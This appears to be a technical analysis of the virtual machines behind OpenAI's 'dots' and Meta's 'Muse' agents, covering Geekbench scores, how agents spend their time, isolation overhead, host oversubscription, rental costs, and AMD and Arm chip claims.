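A lack of memory is unlikely to explain the gap. The Muse machine has nearly as much memory as the dots machine in total and about four times as much per vCPU. If Geekbench 7's larger files caused a shortage, the dots machine would be at greater risk, since nine threads usually need more working memory than two. Slow memory access is a more plausible cause, because the 9D25 has less cache per core and more cores sharing its memory channels. That could lower Muse's score somewhat, but the reports don't include measurements of memory access speed.

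Muse's software may take some processor time away from the benchmark. According to XenoSpectrum, the virtual machine runs a credentials service, a database of past work, and a service called Sentinel that checks outgoing connections. If these used 20% of one vCPU, they would take a tenth of the Muse machine's capacity, but only about 2% of the capacity of a machine with nine vCPUs. Nobody has reported how much these programs use during a Geekbench run, and the dots machine presumably has background programs too.

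Differences between runs could account for much of the remaining gap. "About six times" could mean 5.5 to 6.5, which changes the factor of 1.3 per vCPU to between 1.2 and 1.4. If the newest dots runs scored between about 11,500 and 12,300, or 22% to 30% more than the older run, a Muse machine with two threads of one core would score one-sixth as much even without a cap. A less busy host or higher clock speeds could plausibly produce such an increase. The two machines in the Geekbench 6 list with gains of 1.19 and 1.27 give an idea of ordinary variation, since they had the same description but their single-core scores differed by 1% and their multi-core scores by 6%.

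The Muse machine's single-core score is the most useful figure for deciding between these explanations. A score near 1,600 would mean that one vCPU can run at full speed and the bottleneck appears only when both are busy. In that case, a multi-core score about the same as the single-core score would suggest a cap, while one 20% to 30% higher would suggest two threads on one core. A single-core score near 1,000 would instead suggest busy neighbours or a low clock speed. Repeating the test at different times of day would also help, because scores should stay steady under a fixed cap but vary with competition from neighbours.

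### What the ratio leaves out

The sixfold gap doesn't directly show how quickly either agent loads web pages, which is a large part of what both do, because Geekbench 7 leaves its browser task out of the multi-core test. Muse's browser also runs outside the machine that was tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Meta keeps it in a separate virtual environment, and Adwankar found that his machine connected to another one for browsing. The benchmark also can't show which agent's model responds faster.

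Geekbench also doesn't measure whether an agent completes its task. A dot with nine fast cores could book a flight for the wrong day on a job that Muse gets right. To compare the agents, a tester would have to give both the same jobs and record how many each completed, how long they took and how often the user had to step in.

Chip companies and reviewers have started developing processor tests that are closer to agents' work. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) describes a method that the chip designer Arm developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, using seven agent workloads. Arm claims that its own processor, the AGI CPU, outperforms AMD's EPYC 9755 by an average of 20% per chip and, in a modelled estimate, delivers nearly twice the performance per rack. *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) presents a first attempt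 to measure how much agent work a processor can do without a graphics processor. These tests are more relevant than Geekbench to choosing server hardware, but they still compare processors, not the agents that use them.

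## Which of an agent's tasks benefit from nine cores and 10GB of memory?

Nine cores help most when a dot compiles a program, runs tests in parallel or processes many files at once. They do little to speed up filling in a web form or drafting an email, because the machine spends most of that time waiting for the model or a website. Nearly 10GB of memory is plenty for most office work, but compiling a large program can require more.

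The table gives estimates for common jobs on a machine with nine vCPUs and 9.73GB of memory. They rest on studies of other agents.

| Job | What usually limits it | Gain from nine cores instead of two | Is 10GB enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Waiting for the model | Almost none | Yes |
| Filling in a web form | Waiting for the model and the website | Very small | Yes |
| Converting one spreadsheet | One busy core | Small | Yes, unless the file is huge |
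| Compiling a large program | Many busy cores, sometimes memory | Large | Not always |
| Running a test suite | One busy core, or many if tests run in parallel | Small to large | Usually |
| Keeping many browser tabs open | Memory | Small | Depends on the pages |
| Installing large software packages | Storage and the network | Small | Yes |

### Where an agent's time goes

In most measurements of ordinary agent work, the model takes more time than the computer, but the split depends on the job and on how fast the model runs. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran the agent program Claude Code with two openly available models on a server with two Nvidia H100 accelerators. Tools took 2–29% of the time, and the model took the rest. The tools' share was largest in GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, mainly because of web searches and page downloads.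 Much of that time is spent waiting for remote servers, so a faster dots machine could save only part of it.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs of coding tasks on a 24-core desktop computer. The model took 40–45% of the time, tools took 13–24%, and starting the container and the agent took 31–48%. Most of the start-up time went into preparing a fresh container for each task. A dot keeps its computer between jobs, so it should rarely have to wait for this step. Excluding start-up, tools took an average of 20% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35% with GLM-4.7-Flash. Processor use over a whole run averaged only 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM.

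When the model runs faster, the processor's work takes up a larger share of an agent's time. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, ran a coding agent on two systems. Executing code took 25–38% of the time on the first, which had a 64-core Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000. On the second, which had a 72-core Nvidia processor and a faster H200 accelerator, the share rose to as much as 65%. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra is probably much larger, but OpenAI may also run it on faster hardware, so the processor's share of a dot's time could be higher or lower than in these tests.

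Some agents spend most of their time running software other than the language model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of ten agent applications. In five of them, tools and other software took at least as much time as the language model. For an agent that operates a graphical desktop, the desktop's container took over 70% of the time. For an agent that does machine learning research, running the experiments took 90%. The desktop figure is relevant to dots, which can also operate graphical programs, but it probably includes pauses while windows open and pages load, and more cores would shorten only some of those.

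### Waiting for websites

Nine cores would do little to speed up filling in a web form. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports an average of 6.8 seconds per step for a browser agent in production, so a ten-step form would take 68 seconds. If half a second of each step is processor work on two cores, and that work divides perfectly, nine cores would save about four seconds over the whole form. The real saving would be smaller, because browsers do most of their work on one thread.

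An agent waits just as long for a slow website with nine cores as with two, and that wait can be much longer than the processor work. *SPORK* (2026) includes measurements from BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web and read pages for hard-to-find facts. Tool calls took 37% of the agent's time. The median call lasted 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% lasted about 70 seconds or more.

### One busy core or nine

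Converting a spreadsheet usually takes little processor time. In *Tide*, Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) timed typical agent jobs on an Intel server with no model involved. A PDF task took 0.36 seconds and a finance task took 15 seconds. If a dot needs a minute or two to plan the finance task and check the result, even instant processing would save only a small part of the total time.

Nine cores may not speed up the conversion of spreadsheets. Agents often write their scripts in Python, whose global interpreter lock normally lets only one thread execute Python code at a time. Raj and colleagues point out that this prevents threads from using several cores for heavy calculations. A script can avoid the lock by starting several processes, each with its own memory. A dot converting 90 spreadsheets could start nine processes and give each one ten files. For a single file, dots and Muse would probably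 take about the same time, since their estimated single-core scores are close.

Compiling a large program is easier to divide among cores. A compiler can usually translate each source file separately, so nine cores can work on nine files at once. A program called a linker then joins the results, often using mainly one core.

Test suites vary more in how much they benefit from extra cores. Pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs, runs tests one after another unless the user adds an extension that runs them in parallel. A dot benefits from nine cores here only if it sets up this extension and the tests don't interfere with each other, for example by writing to the same file.

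Coding agents run tests so often that saving a few seconds per run can add up over a long job. Zheng and colleagues found that tests took 73% of the time spent on terminal commands with Haiku and 45% with GLM. In 85% of Haiku runs and 97% of GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case it made 56 consecutive retries.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing two cores with nine. The researchers used an Azure virtual machine with an AMD EPYC processor. They recorded the output of the model Gemini 3 Flash and replayed it so that every test ran the same commands, while they varied the number of cores and the model's response time.

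| Work | Speedup from two to eight cores, model at recorded speed | Speedup with the model three times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| Coding | 1.88 times | 1.09 times |
| Searching a local document collection | 13.0 times | 8.9 times |

Four times as many cores produced a 13-fold speedup because the requests shared the cores and a new one arrived every two seconds on average. Two cores couldn't keep up, so the requests delayed each other. Eight cores mostly removed that delay. A single request of this kind used about two cores at its peak, so a dot doing one search at a time would gain much less.

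The coding result also comes from overlapping requests. A dot works for one person, but it can have several jobs under way, and the model can return several commands at once. The extra cores are most useful when those jobs or commands run at the same time.

### A ten-minute job on two cores and on nine

Amdahl's law also applies to a whole agent job, with the model's time as part of the work that more cores can't shorten. Suppose a dot takes ten minutes to fix a bug on a machine with two cores. It spends eight minutes waiting for the model and for websites, and two minutes on tests that keep both cores fully busy. The tests therefore need four core-minutes of work. If they divide perfectly among nine equal cores, they take 4 / 9, or about 0.44 minutes:

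8 + 0.44 ≈ 8.4 minutes

The larger machine saves about 93 seconds, or 16% of the job. Unlimited cores would save at most two minutes. The result barely changes if we use the sixfold Geekbench gap between dots and Muse instead of the nine-to-two core ratio. The tests would then take 20 seconds, and the whole job about 8.3 minutes.

With a faster model, the same tests take up a larger share of the job's time. If the eight minutes of waiting fell to three, the job would take five minutes on two cores and 3.4 on nine, a saving of 31%. Raj and colleagues saw this shift when they moved to a faster accelerator.

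The model's choices can still affect run time more than the number of cores does. When Zheng and colleagues ran one coding task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the agent found a different solution each time. A user who timed one job on each of two machines could easily mistake this variation for a difference in hardware.

### When memory or storage runs out

An agent program needs little memory while it waits for the model. Zheng and colleagues measured about 185MB for Claude Code. Running tests and installing software raised the total to between 500MB and 2GB, usually for a second or two. The highest peak, about 4GB, came from a medical imaging library in a run that averaged only 264MB. Every job in their study would have fitted in the 10GB of memory on a dots machine, and probably in the 8GB on a Muse machine.

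Larger programs can need more than nine cores and 10GB of memory. Chang and colleagues found a median peak of about 0.8GB in the containers where agents' commands ran, but one session reached 28GB while compiling and testing, nearly three times the memory of a dots machine. When Linux runs out of memory, it may stop a process to free some, and the dot then has to redo the work in a way that uses less.

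Using all nine cores makes a memory shortage more likely. If compiling one file takes 1.5GB, compiling nine at once takes 13.5GB, more than the machine's 10GB. A dot would have to compile only about five at a time to leave some memory for the operating system, so nearly half of the cores would be idle. A Muse machine compiling two files at once would need only 3GB. The dots machine would still finish sooner, but by less than its core count suggests.

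Some data won't fit in 10GB of memory. The document search in the study by Choi and colleagues used up to 98GB of memory to hold an index of Wikipedia passages. A dot would need a smaller collection, an index on disk or an online search service.

Browser tabs use memory even when nobody is looking at them. If a complex page takes 300MB, 30 such pages need 9GB, almost all of the dots machine's 9.73GB. Browsers can unload inactive tabs, but then have to reload the pages later. *TrEnv-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) saves memory by letting several agents share a browser. Together with other changes, this cut memory use by up to 61% compared with E2B, a service that runs agents in virtual machines. Sharing weakens the separation between agents, so it is less suitable for a personal agent with signed-in accounts. If OpenAI runs a dot's browser on a separate machine, as Meta does for Muse,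 the tabs use none of the dots machine's memory.

Storage may run out before memory. Zheng and colleagues used container images, each of which holds a project and the software it needs. The images averaged 3.5GB, and the largest was 17.3GB. A dot with 32GB of storage could hold only a few average projects alongside its operating system and its owner's files.

Disk speed can also limit a job. In one set of coding tasks, Choi and colleagues found that even at the lowest request rate, the disk was already writing about 200MB per second, close to its maximum of 207MB per second. At higher request rates, the cores spent more time waiting for the disk. We don't know how fast a dots machine's disk is, because the Geekbench scores don't measure it.

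### The cost of isolating each agent

Giving each agent its own virtual machine slows it somewhat, because this adds a layer between program and processor. DeepInfra, which hosts AI models and agents, reports a test of this slowdown in *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents. Here's What We Measured* (2026). DeepInfra replayed recorded traffic from one of its agents at a fixed pace, without a live model, so differences in the model's answers couldn't affect the results.

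Each step of the replay required the processor to run program logic with many branches, start code in a sandbox, and move large amounts of data through memory. DeepInfra ran the replay on four processors, using 20 physical cores of each with one thread per core. On each processor, it compared ordinary containers with microVMs, which are small virtual machines with few emulated devices.

The microVMs made typical work 1.5 to 2 times slower and starting processes about 5 to 13.5 times slower. For the program logic, DeepInfra published the times on each processor:

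| Processor | Container | MicroVM | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 29 ms | 58 ms | 2.0 times |
| AMD Turin | 35 ms | 87 ms | 2.5 times |
| Intel Granite Rapids | 51 ms | 103 ms | 2.0 times |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 64 ms | 122 ms | 1.9 times |

AMD's slowdown is above the range DeepInfra gives for typical work. Meta's hosts use Turin processors, but DeepInfra didn't test Zen 4, the older design that appears in the dots results.

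Nvidia supplied early Vera hardware for the study, and DeepInfra plans to build on the chip. DeepInfra says it finalized its method before the hardware arrived, but the relationship is still a reason for caution about Vera's lead over its rivals. It matters less for the overhead of isolation, which is measured by comparing each processor with itself. DeepInfra tested only its own microVM software, which is a bigger source of uncertainty because OpenAI's may be faster or slower.

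The slowdown from the microVM would be hard to notice on most errands. It added 52 milliseconds to a step on the AMD processor, less than 1% of the 6.8 seconds that an average browser step takes. Compiling can slow down more because it can start thousands of short processes. Suppose starting a process takes 1 millisecond in a container and 10 in a microVM. A build that starts 3,000 processes would then need 27 more seconds of processor time, which would add 13.5 seconds to the build on two cores but 3 seconds on nine.

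The overhead for a dot could be lower than in DeepInfra's test. DeepInfra describes the test as "sandboxed code-execution spawning", which may include setting up a new sandbox, whereas a dot can start a program in a virtual machine that is already running. The Geekbench scores already reflect the general overhead of virtualisation, because the benchmark ran inside the virtual machines. But Geekbench mostly runs long calculations, so its scores probably don't reflect most of the overhead of starting processes.

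Creating an isolated environment takes time too. Huang and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds to 10 seconds to set up a container's private network and 10 to 800 milliseconds to set up its file system. A dot would face similar delays when OpenAI creates its machine, and perhaps some of them again if OpenAI suspends the machine while the dot is idle.

Isolation also uses memory. Huang and colleagues found that microVMs on one host keep separate copies of identical files in memory. Wu and colleagues note that memory is also wasted if the host keeps reserving a tool's peak memory after the tool finishes. Their system, Tide, lets the agent program signal when it no longer needs this memory. In tests with three coding agents, Tide reduced the memory held on the host by 34–45%, but the agents took 1–5% longer to run.

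### Benchmarks made for agents

Geekbench doesn't measure the overhead of starting many processes or an agent's long waits. Roach's benchmark for Tom's Hardware, published on 29 October, measures throughput, the amount of agent work a processor completes in a given time. A server processor could score well on it by running many agents at once, even if each is slow, whereas Geekbench 7's multi-core score improves when a single task finishes sooner.

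Roach's benchmark ran without a graphics processor, so it leaves out the time a large model spends running on accelerators. That is often most of an agent's working time, so the benchmark can't predict how long a dot takes to finish a job. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests the accelerators and the software that runs the model by replaying recorded coding sessions, including the delays caused by tools.

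Arm's test method combines tests of single components, such as databases and web servers, with tests of complete agent jobs. In *智能体AI重写CPU考卷* (陶, 2026), Ravi Malhotra of Arm says that software development needs high speed for each agent because compiling and testing take a lot of processor time. A personal assistant needs much less because it mostly performs short operations, such as opening a web page or querying a database. Malhotra suggests that one or two agents per core may be enough for coding.

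By that standard, nine vCPUs is generous for one dot, even for coding. OpenAI may have chosen the size for short bursts of heavy work rather than average use. Arm sells server processors and so has an interest in how the industry tests them, but measurements by Zheng and colleagues also show coding agents using only a small part of one core on average.

### What users say about the speed of dots

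Early accounts of dots cover convenience more than speed. 象先志 complained that the computer lagged during manual control, but the lag could have come from a poor connection rather than a slow processor, because the screen image has to travel from the data centre to the user and each click has to travel back.

More cores wouldn't have fixed the problems Voorhees had with his dot. It kept everything in one long conversation that he couldn't search, and separate projects became mixed together. When an idea grew into a large project, he moved it to a Codex thread and let the dot manage it. If other owners do the same, some of the compiling and testing that would benefit most from nine cores may run on a different machine.

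The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports that dots also stumbled during a live public demo, and treats this as a question of reliability and oversight. The model, the network, an overloaded service or the virtual machine could have caused the problem, so it isn't evidence that the machine is too small.

In *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK today*, TechRadar's reviewer most values what a dot does without being asked, and says it spotted something the reviewer had completely missed. Speed matters less for this kind of work, because an owner who doesn't know a job is running won't notice whether it takes ten minutes or 8.4.

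## How many such machines fit on a server, and what does that imply for cost?

A host with one EPYC 9V74 can hold 17 machines like the one in the dots results if each vCPU gets its own thread, or 8 if each vCPU gets a whole core. OpenAI can probably fit many more, because most dots use little processor time at any given moment. Renting a similar machine around the clock at a public cloud price would cost about $340 a month, but OpenAI almost certainly pays much less.

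### The limit without oversubscription

Oversubscription means allocating virtual machines more total processor time than the host has. Without it, the number of machines that fit is the host's thread or core count divided by the vCPUs per machine, rounded down. The 9V74 has 80 cores and 160 threads, so it fits 17 nine-vCPU machines if each vCPU is a thread, with 7 threads left over, or 8 if each vCPU is a core, with 8 cores left over. The 9D25 that runs Muse has 128 cores and 256 threads.

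| Processor and machine | Machines if a vCPU is a thread | Memory they need | Machines if a vCPU is a core | Memory they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9V74, nine vCPUs and 9.73GB each | 17 | 165GB | 8 | 78GB |
| EPYC 9D25, two vCPUs and 8GB each | 128 | 1,024GB | 64 | 512GB |

The figure of 17 may be slightly too high, because cloud operators often avoid putting two customers on the same core. Nine threads fill four cores and half of a fifth, so under that rule each dots machine takes up five cores and the host holds 16 machines.

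The Geekbench scores don't show which case applies to dots. The nine vCPUs probably ran on more than five cores during the test, but a host can spread nine threads over nine cores when it is lightly loaded and move them onto fewer cores when it gets busy. For Muse, 128 machines is the more likely figure, because its low multi-core score suggests that each machine gets only about one core's worth of processor time, and the 9D25 has 128 cores.

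The host also needs some capacity for the hypervisor, network traffic and storage. If it reserves four cores for these, the 9V74 holds 16 dots machines instead of 17 if each vCPU is a thread. It still holds 8 if each vCPU is a core, because eight cores were already spare. Some operators move this work to a data processing unit, a separate chip that, according to Arm (2026), handles networking, storage, security and the isolation of infrastructure.

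### Why a host can hold more dots than it has cores for

Agents rarely keep a processor busy. When Zheng and colleagues measured a coding agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, it used an average of 13% of one core. At that rate, 17 dots would together use about 2.2 of the host's 80 cores, so reserving nine threads for each would leave most of the processor idle.

Memory is harder to share. A processor of the 9V74's generation has 12 memory channels, and one 64GB module in each gives 768GB. Seventeen dots machines need about a fifth of that. If OpenAI filled the memory instead, 78 machines would fit, with 702 vCPUs on 160 threads, or 4.4 vCPUs per thread.

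This could explain why the machine has nine vCPUs but only about 1.1GB of memory for each. An idle vCPU uses almost none of the host's processing time, whereas memory reserved for one machine isn't available to another. Having many vCPUs and little memory therefore makes sense for a company that plans to oversubscribe its processors. Muse machines have about 4GB per vCPU, and 128 of them would need more than 768GB. On a host with 768GB, Meta would run out of memory before it ran out of threads, so it would gain little from oversubscription unless it installed larger memory modules.

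The risk for OpenAI is that too many dots will be busy at once. Suppose 78 dots share the 80-core host, and each spends 2% of its time on jobs that keep all nine vCPUs busy. If those jobs start independently, more than eight overlap only about 0.003% of the time. If each dot spends 10% of its time on such jobs, more than eight overlap 38% of the time, and some slow down when that happens.

Real jobs don't start independently, because many owners want a briefing before work and offices in one time zone open at about the same hour. OpenAI could reduce the overlap by mixing customers from different time zones on each host.

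A host can also allocate more memory than it has, since a Linux machine seldom uses its full allotment. This is riskier than oversubscribing the processor, because a shortage of processor time makes jobs take longer, while a host short of memory has to move data to disk, which is far slower, or shut a machine down.

### Does an idle dot's machine stay on?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether a dot's machine stays on while the dot is idle. An "always on" agent doesn't need a machine that runs all the time, because a small central service could store the schedules and incoming messages of thousands of dots and start each dot's machine only when there is work for it.

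To pause a virtual machine, the host stops its vCPUs, saves its memory to disk, and gives the cores and memory to other machines. To restore it, the host loads the saved memory, and every program continues from where it stopped. Reading 9.73GB from a drive that delivers 3GB per second takes 3.2 seconds. If programs need only 500MB at first, the host can load that part in about 0.2 seconds and resume the machine sooner. The model often takes several seconds to produce its first command, so the host could restore the machine during that time without the owner noticing.

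While a machine is paused, its connections to outside services can time out, and a program that checks a price every minute stops checking. OpenAI would have to run such checks somewhere else or wake the machine for each one.

XenoSpectrum's report on Muse suggests that Meta pauses or replaces its machines. It is less clear whether OpenAI does the same with dots. Owners can open a dot's computer at any time, but that would also be possible if the machine were paused and could be restored quickly. Dots also look for useful work when they have no task, so their machines may be idle less often than those of agents that wait for a prompt. About a month before the launch, Friar (2026) wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, an OpenAI post, that always-on agents place different demands on chips, power and latency than training or high-volume use of models, but the post doesn't discuss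 pausing.

An owner could test this by asking a dot to run a small background program that writes the time to a file every minute. Gaps in the recorded times would indicate pauses. A file without gaps would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI's software might count the program as activity and keep the machine on.

### What a similar machine costs to rent

Amazon's c7a.2xlarge is a reasonable public comparison. It has eight vCPUs and 16GB of memory, and each vCPU is a whole core of AMD's Zen 4 design, which the 9V74 also uses. In 2025 its on-demand price in Northern Virginia was about $0.41 an hour with Linux. Scaling from eight vCPUs to nine, over an average month of 730 hours, gives:

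$0.41 × 9/8 × 730 ≈ $337 a month

If the vCPUs in a dots machine are threads, the older c6a.2xlarge is a better comparison. It has eight threads and 16GB of memory and costs about $0.31 an hour, so the same calculation gives roughly $250. Neither figure includes disk space or network traffic, and prices may have changed since.

These figures are an upper reference point for OpenAI's cost. They include Amazon's profit and a premium for the convenience of renting a single machine by the hour, whereas OpenAI rents or owns computing capacity on a very large scale. Amazon's machines also have nearly twice as much memory per vCPU as the dots machines. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that each machine runs all month and doesn't share its processor time with other machines.

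The number of hours makes a large difference at the higher price:

| Time the machine runs | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| All day | $337 |
| Eight hours a day | $112 |
| One hour a day | $14 |

At Amazon's price, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber's $20 a month would cover about 43 hours of the machine, or less than an hour and a half a day, with nothing left for the accelerators that run GPT-6 Astra. To offer dots to Plus subscribers, OpenAI must therefore be paying far less than Amazon's price for capacity, oversubscribing or pausing the machines, or subsidising the service, and it may well be doing all of these.

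The processor's price gives a rough idea of how much cheaper owned hardware could be. The 9V74 has no public list price, but AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) lists the newer EPYC 9965 at $11,988. That chip has 192 cores and 384 threads, so nine threads cost about $280 and nine cores about $560, or between $5 and $9 a month over five years. The rest of the server, electricity, the building and staff are extra, and could well cost more than the processor.

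### More agents, more processors

Agents have made ordinary processors more important to the AI business. 彦秋 (2026), in *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手*, cites a forecast from the research firm TrendForce that AI servers will move from one processor for every eight accelerators to one for every two, or even one for one. TrendForce also estimates that processors with Intel and AMD's x86 design had nearly 90% of the server market in 2025, while Arm-based processors had just over 10%.

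Part of the reason is that accelerators are too expensive to leave idle. When an agent queries a database or waits for its owner's approval, the graphics processor assigned to it may have nothing to do. TechSpot reports that the software company Anyscale needed only an eighth as many graphics processors for one workload after it separated the stages that mainly use CPUs from those that mainly use accelerators. Dots have a similar separation if their virtual machines run on hosts without accelerators, but the Geekbench results don't show whether they do.

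OpenAI also needs processors to run its accelerators. Its own accelerator, Jalapeño, runs finished models and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), isn't designed to train new ones. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026 and more in 2027. The EPYC Turin hosts that Roach described each have 1.5TB of memory, according to a Chinese summary of that article, Sina's *OpenAI自研Jalapeño ASIC量产部署，因“务实”选择AMD Turin主机* (2026).

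Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, called the choice of Turin "pragmatic". Ho said Turin met all of Jalapeño's requirements and that OpenAI's partners already knew the platform well, which made deployment faster. Ho considered Nvidia's new server processor, Vera, "a little bit behind" in maturity.

We can infer little from this about what dots will run on. A Jalapeño host feeds data to accelerators, so it benefits from fast individual cores and quick connections to other chips. A dots host runs customers' virtual machines, and a company that runs millions of small ones mainly needs many cores that are cheap and use little power. The two jobs may therefore go to different suppliers.

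### AMD's claim against Nvidia

Chip companies now compete for the second job, and they compare whole racks. A rack is a cabinet of servers with a fixed supply of power and cooling, so a company whose processor uses less power can win by fitting more servers into each rack.

AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) reports that a 100-kilowatt rack of EPYC 9965 processors does 2.37 times as much work as a rack with Nvidia's 88-core Vera. AMD has an interest in this result because it sells the EPYC and competes with Nvidia for these customers.

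For the calculation in its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026), AMD estimated Vera's performance by multiplying its own measurements of Grace, Nvidia's previous processor, by 1.63. That factor came from selected test results that the hardware site Phoronix published in May. AMD didn't test Vera for this calculation, which also doesn't use tests of full racks. AMD estimated that a server with two EPYC processors needs 1.18 times the power of a Vera server, so a rack holds only 0.85 times as many. Each EPYC has 2.18 times as many cores, so the EPYC rack has 1.86 times as many cores in total.

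Core count therefore explains most of the lead:

2.37 ≈ 1.86 × 1.27

The estimated advantage per core is a factor of 1.27, which depends heavily on AMD's assumption that Vera is 1.63 times as fast as Grace. If Vera were twice as fast on these workloads, the lead would shrink from 2.37 to 1.93. AMD also applied the same 1.63 to all six workloads, although a new processor rarely improves equally on everything.

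The tests cover general computing, Java programs, web serving, two kinds of fast data storage, and relational databases. Agents depend on such services, but none of the tests runs an agent through a job. AMD acknowledges this and calls the results a "directional comparison".

AMD also says that a rack of its current processors can hold more than 27,000 cores. Before any oversubscription, that would be enough for about 3,000 dots machines if each virtual CPU had its own core, or 6,000 if each had one thread. For its newest processors, AMD estimates the number of agents from the number of threads, and warns that real capacity will vary. Capacity depends heavily on machine size, so the top model, the EPYC 9996, has enough threads (512) for only 56 machines with nine threads each.

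### Arm's claim against AMD

Arm sold only processor designs until March 2026, when it introduced its first production chip, the 136-core AGI CPU. Uko reported the chip's modelled rack performance, which 陶 puts at 1.99 times that of AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755. The ratio is about 1.7 for tools that agents use, 2.2 for databases and caches, and 2 for complete agent jobs.

Most of this lead comes from the Arm servers' lower power draw. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026) reports that a 24-kilowatt rack holds 21 to 23 Arm servers but 13 of the AMD servers, which draw 1,700 watts each. The rack therefore fits 1.6 to 1.8 times as many Arm servers, and Arm's claimed 20% average lead per chip accounts for the rest.

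The 20% is an average of very uneven results. Arm's chip was 97% faster on fastText, a program that classifies text, and 13% faster on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. It was 12% slower on the database MySQL and 5% slower on Milvus, a database for searching text by meaning. Without fastText, the average lead would fall to between 7% and 10%, depending on the kind of average Arm used. The SWE-bench result is the most relevant of these for a dot that writes code.

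Arm calls the benchmarks independent. Signal65 wrote the comparison but ran no hardware tests of its own, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, which helped Arm develop the method, have interests too. In its launch post for the AGI CPU, Arm names Meta as lead partner, customer and co-developer, and lists OpenAI among the launch partners. Fujitsu designs its own Arm-based server processors. Meta and OpenAI also gain from stronger competition among their suppliers, and benchmarks of both companies' agents suggest that they run on AMD processors. As large buyers, Meta and OpenAI have good reason to want a test that reflects real agent work, but that doesn't make them neutral about a chip that Meta helped design.

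Arm also tested how long it takes to create a sandbox, an isolated environment for an agent's code. 陶 reports that this took up to 45% less time on Arm than on the EPYC 9965, and that Arm's overhead was also much lower when several containers shared one core. These tests are closer to the problem OpenAI faces with dots than a database benchmark is. But they used containers, and restoring a paused virtual machine may give a different result.

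### Why the claims don't combine into a ranking

Multiplying the two results does not show that an Arm rack does 4.7 times the work of a Vera rack, because the two companies used different AMD processors and almost nothing else matches either.

| | AMD's claim | Arm's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Result per rack | 2.37 times Nvidia Vera | 1.99 times EPYC 9755 |
| AMD processor | EPYC 9965, 192 cores | EPYC 9755, 128 cores |
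| Power per rack | 100 kilowatts | 24 kilowatts |
| Workloads | Six, all services that agents rely on | Seven, including complete agent jobs |
| Figures for the rival chip | Estimated from an older Nvidia chip | Chip results, scaled up to a modelled rack |

A lead per rack also doesn't mean that each agent runs faster. In DeepInfra's test, which gave every processor the same number of cores, Vera finished the program logic sooner than AMD's Turin. The per-rack result and DeepInfra's could both be right, because a rack with many slower cores can do more total work even if each job takes longer.

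How OpenAI defines a vCPU could determine whether AMD's or Arm's chip holds more machines like those in the dots results for the same power. The EPYC 9755 is rated at 500 watts and Arm's chip at 300, so, as xpu.pub points out, five Arm chips fit into the power budget of three EPYCs. Arm's cores run one thread each, so five chips hold 75 machines with nine vCPUs under either definition. Three EPYCs hold 84 if a vCPU is a thread, but only 42 if it is a whole core.
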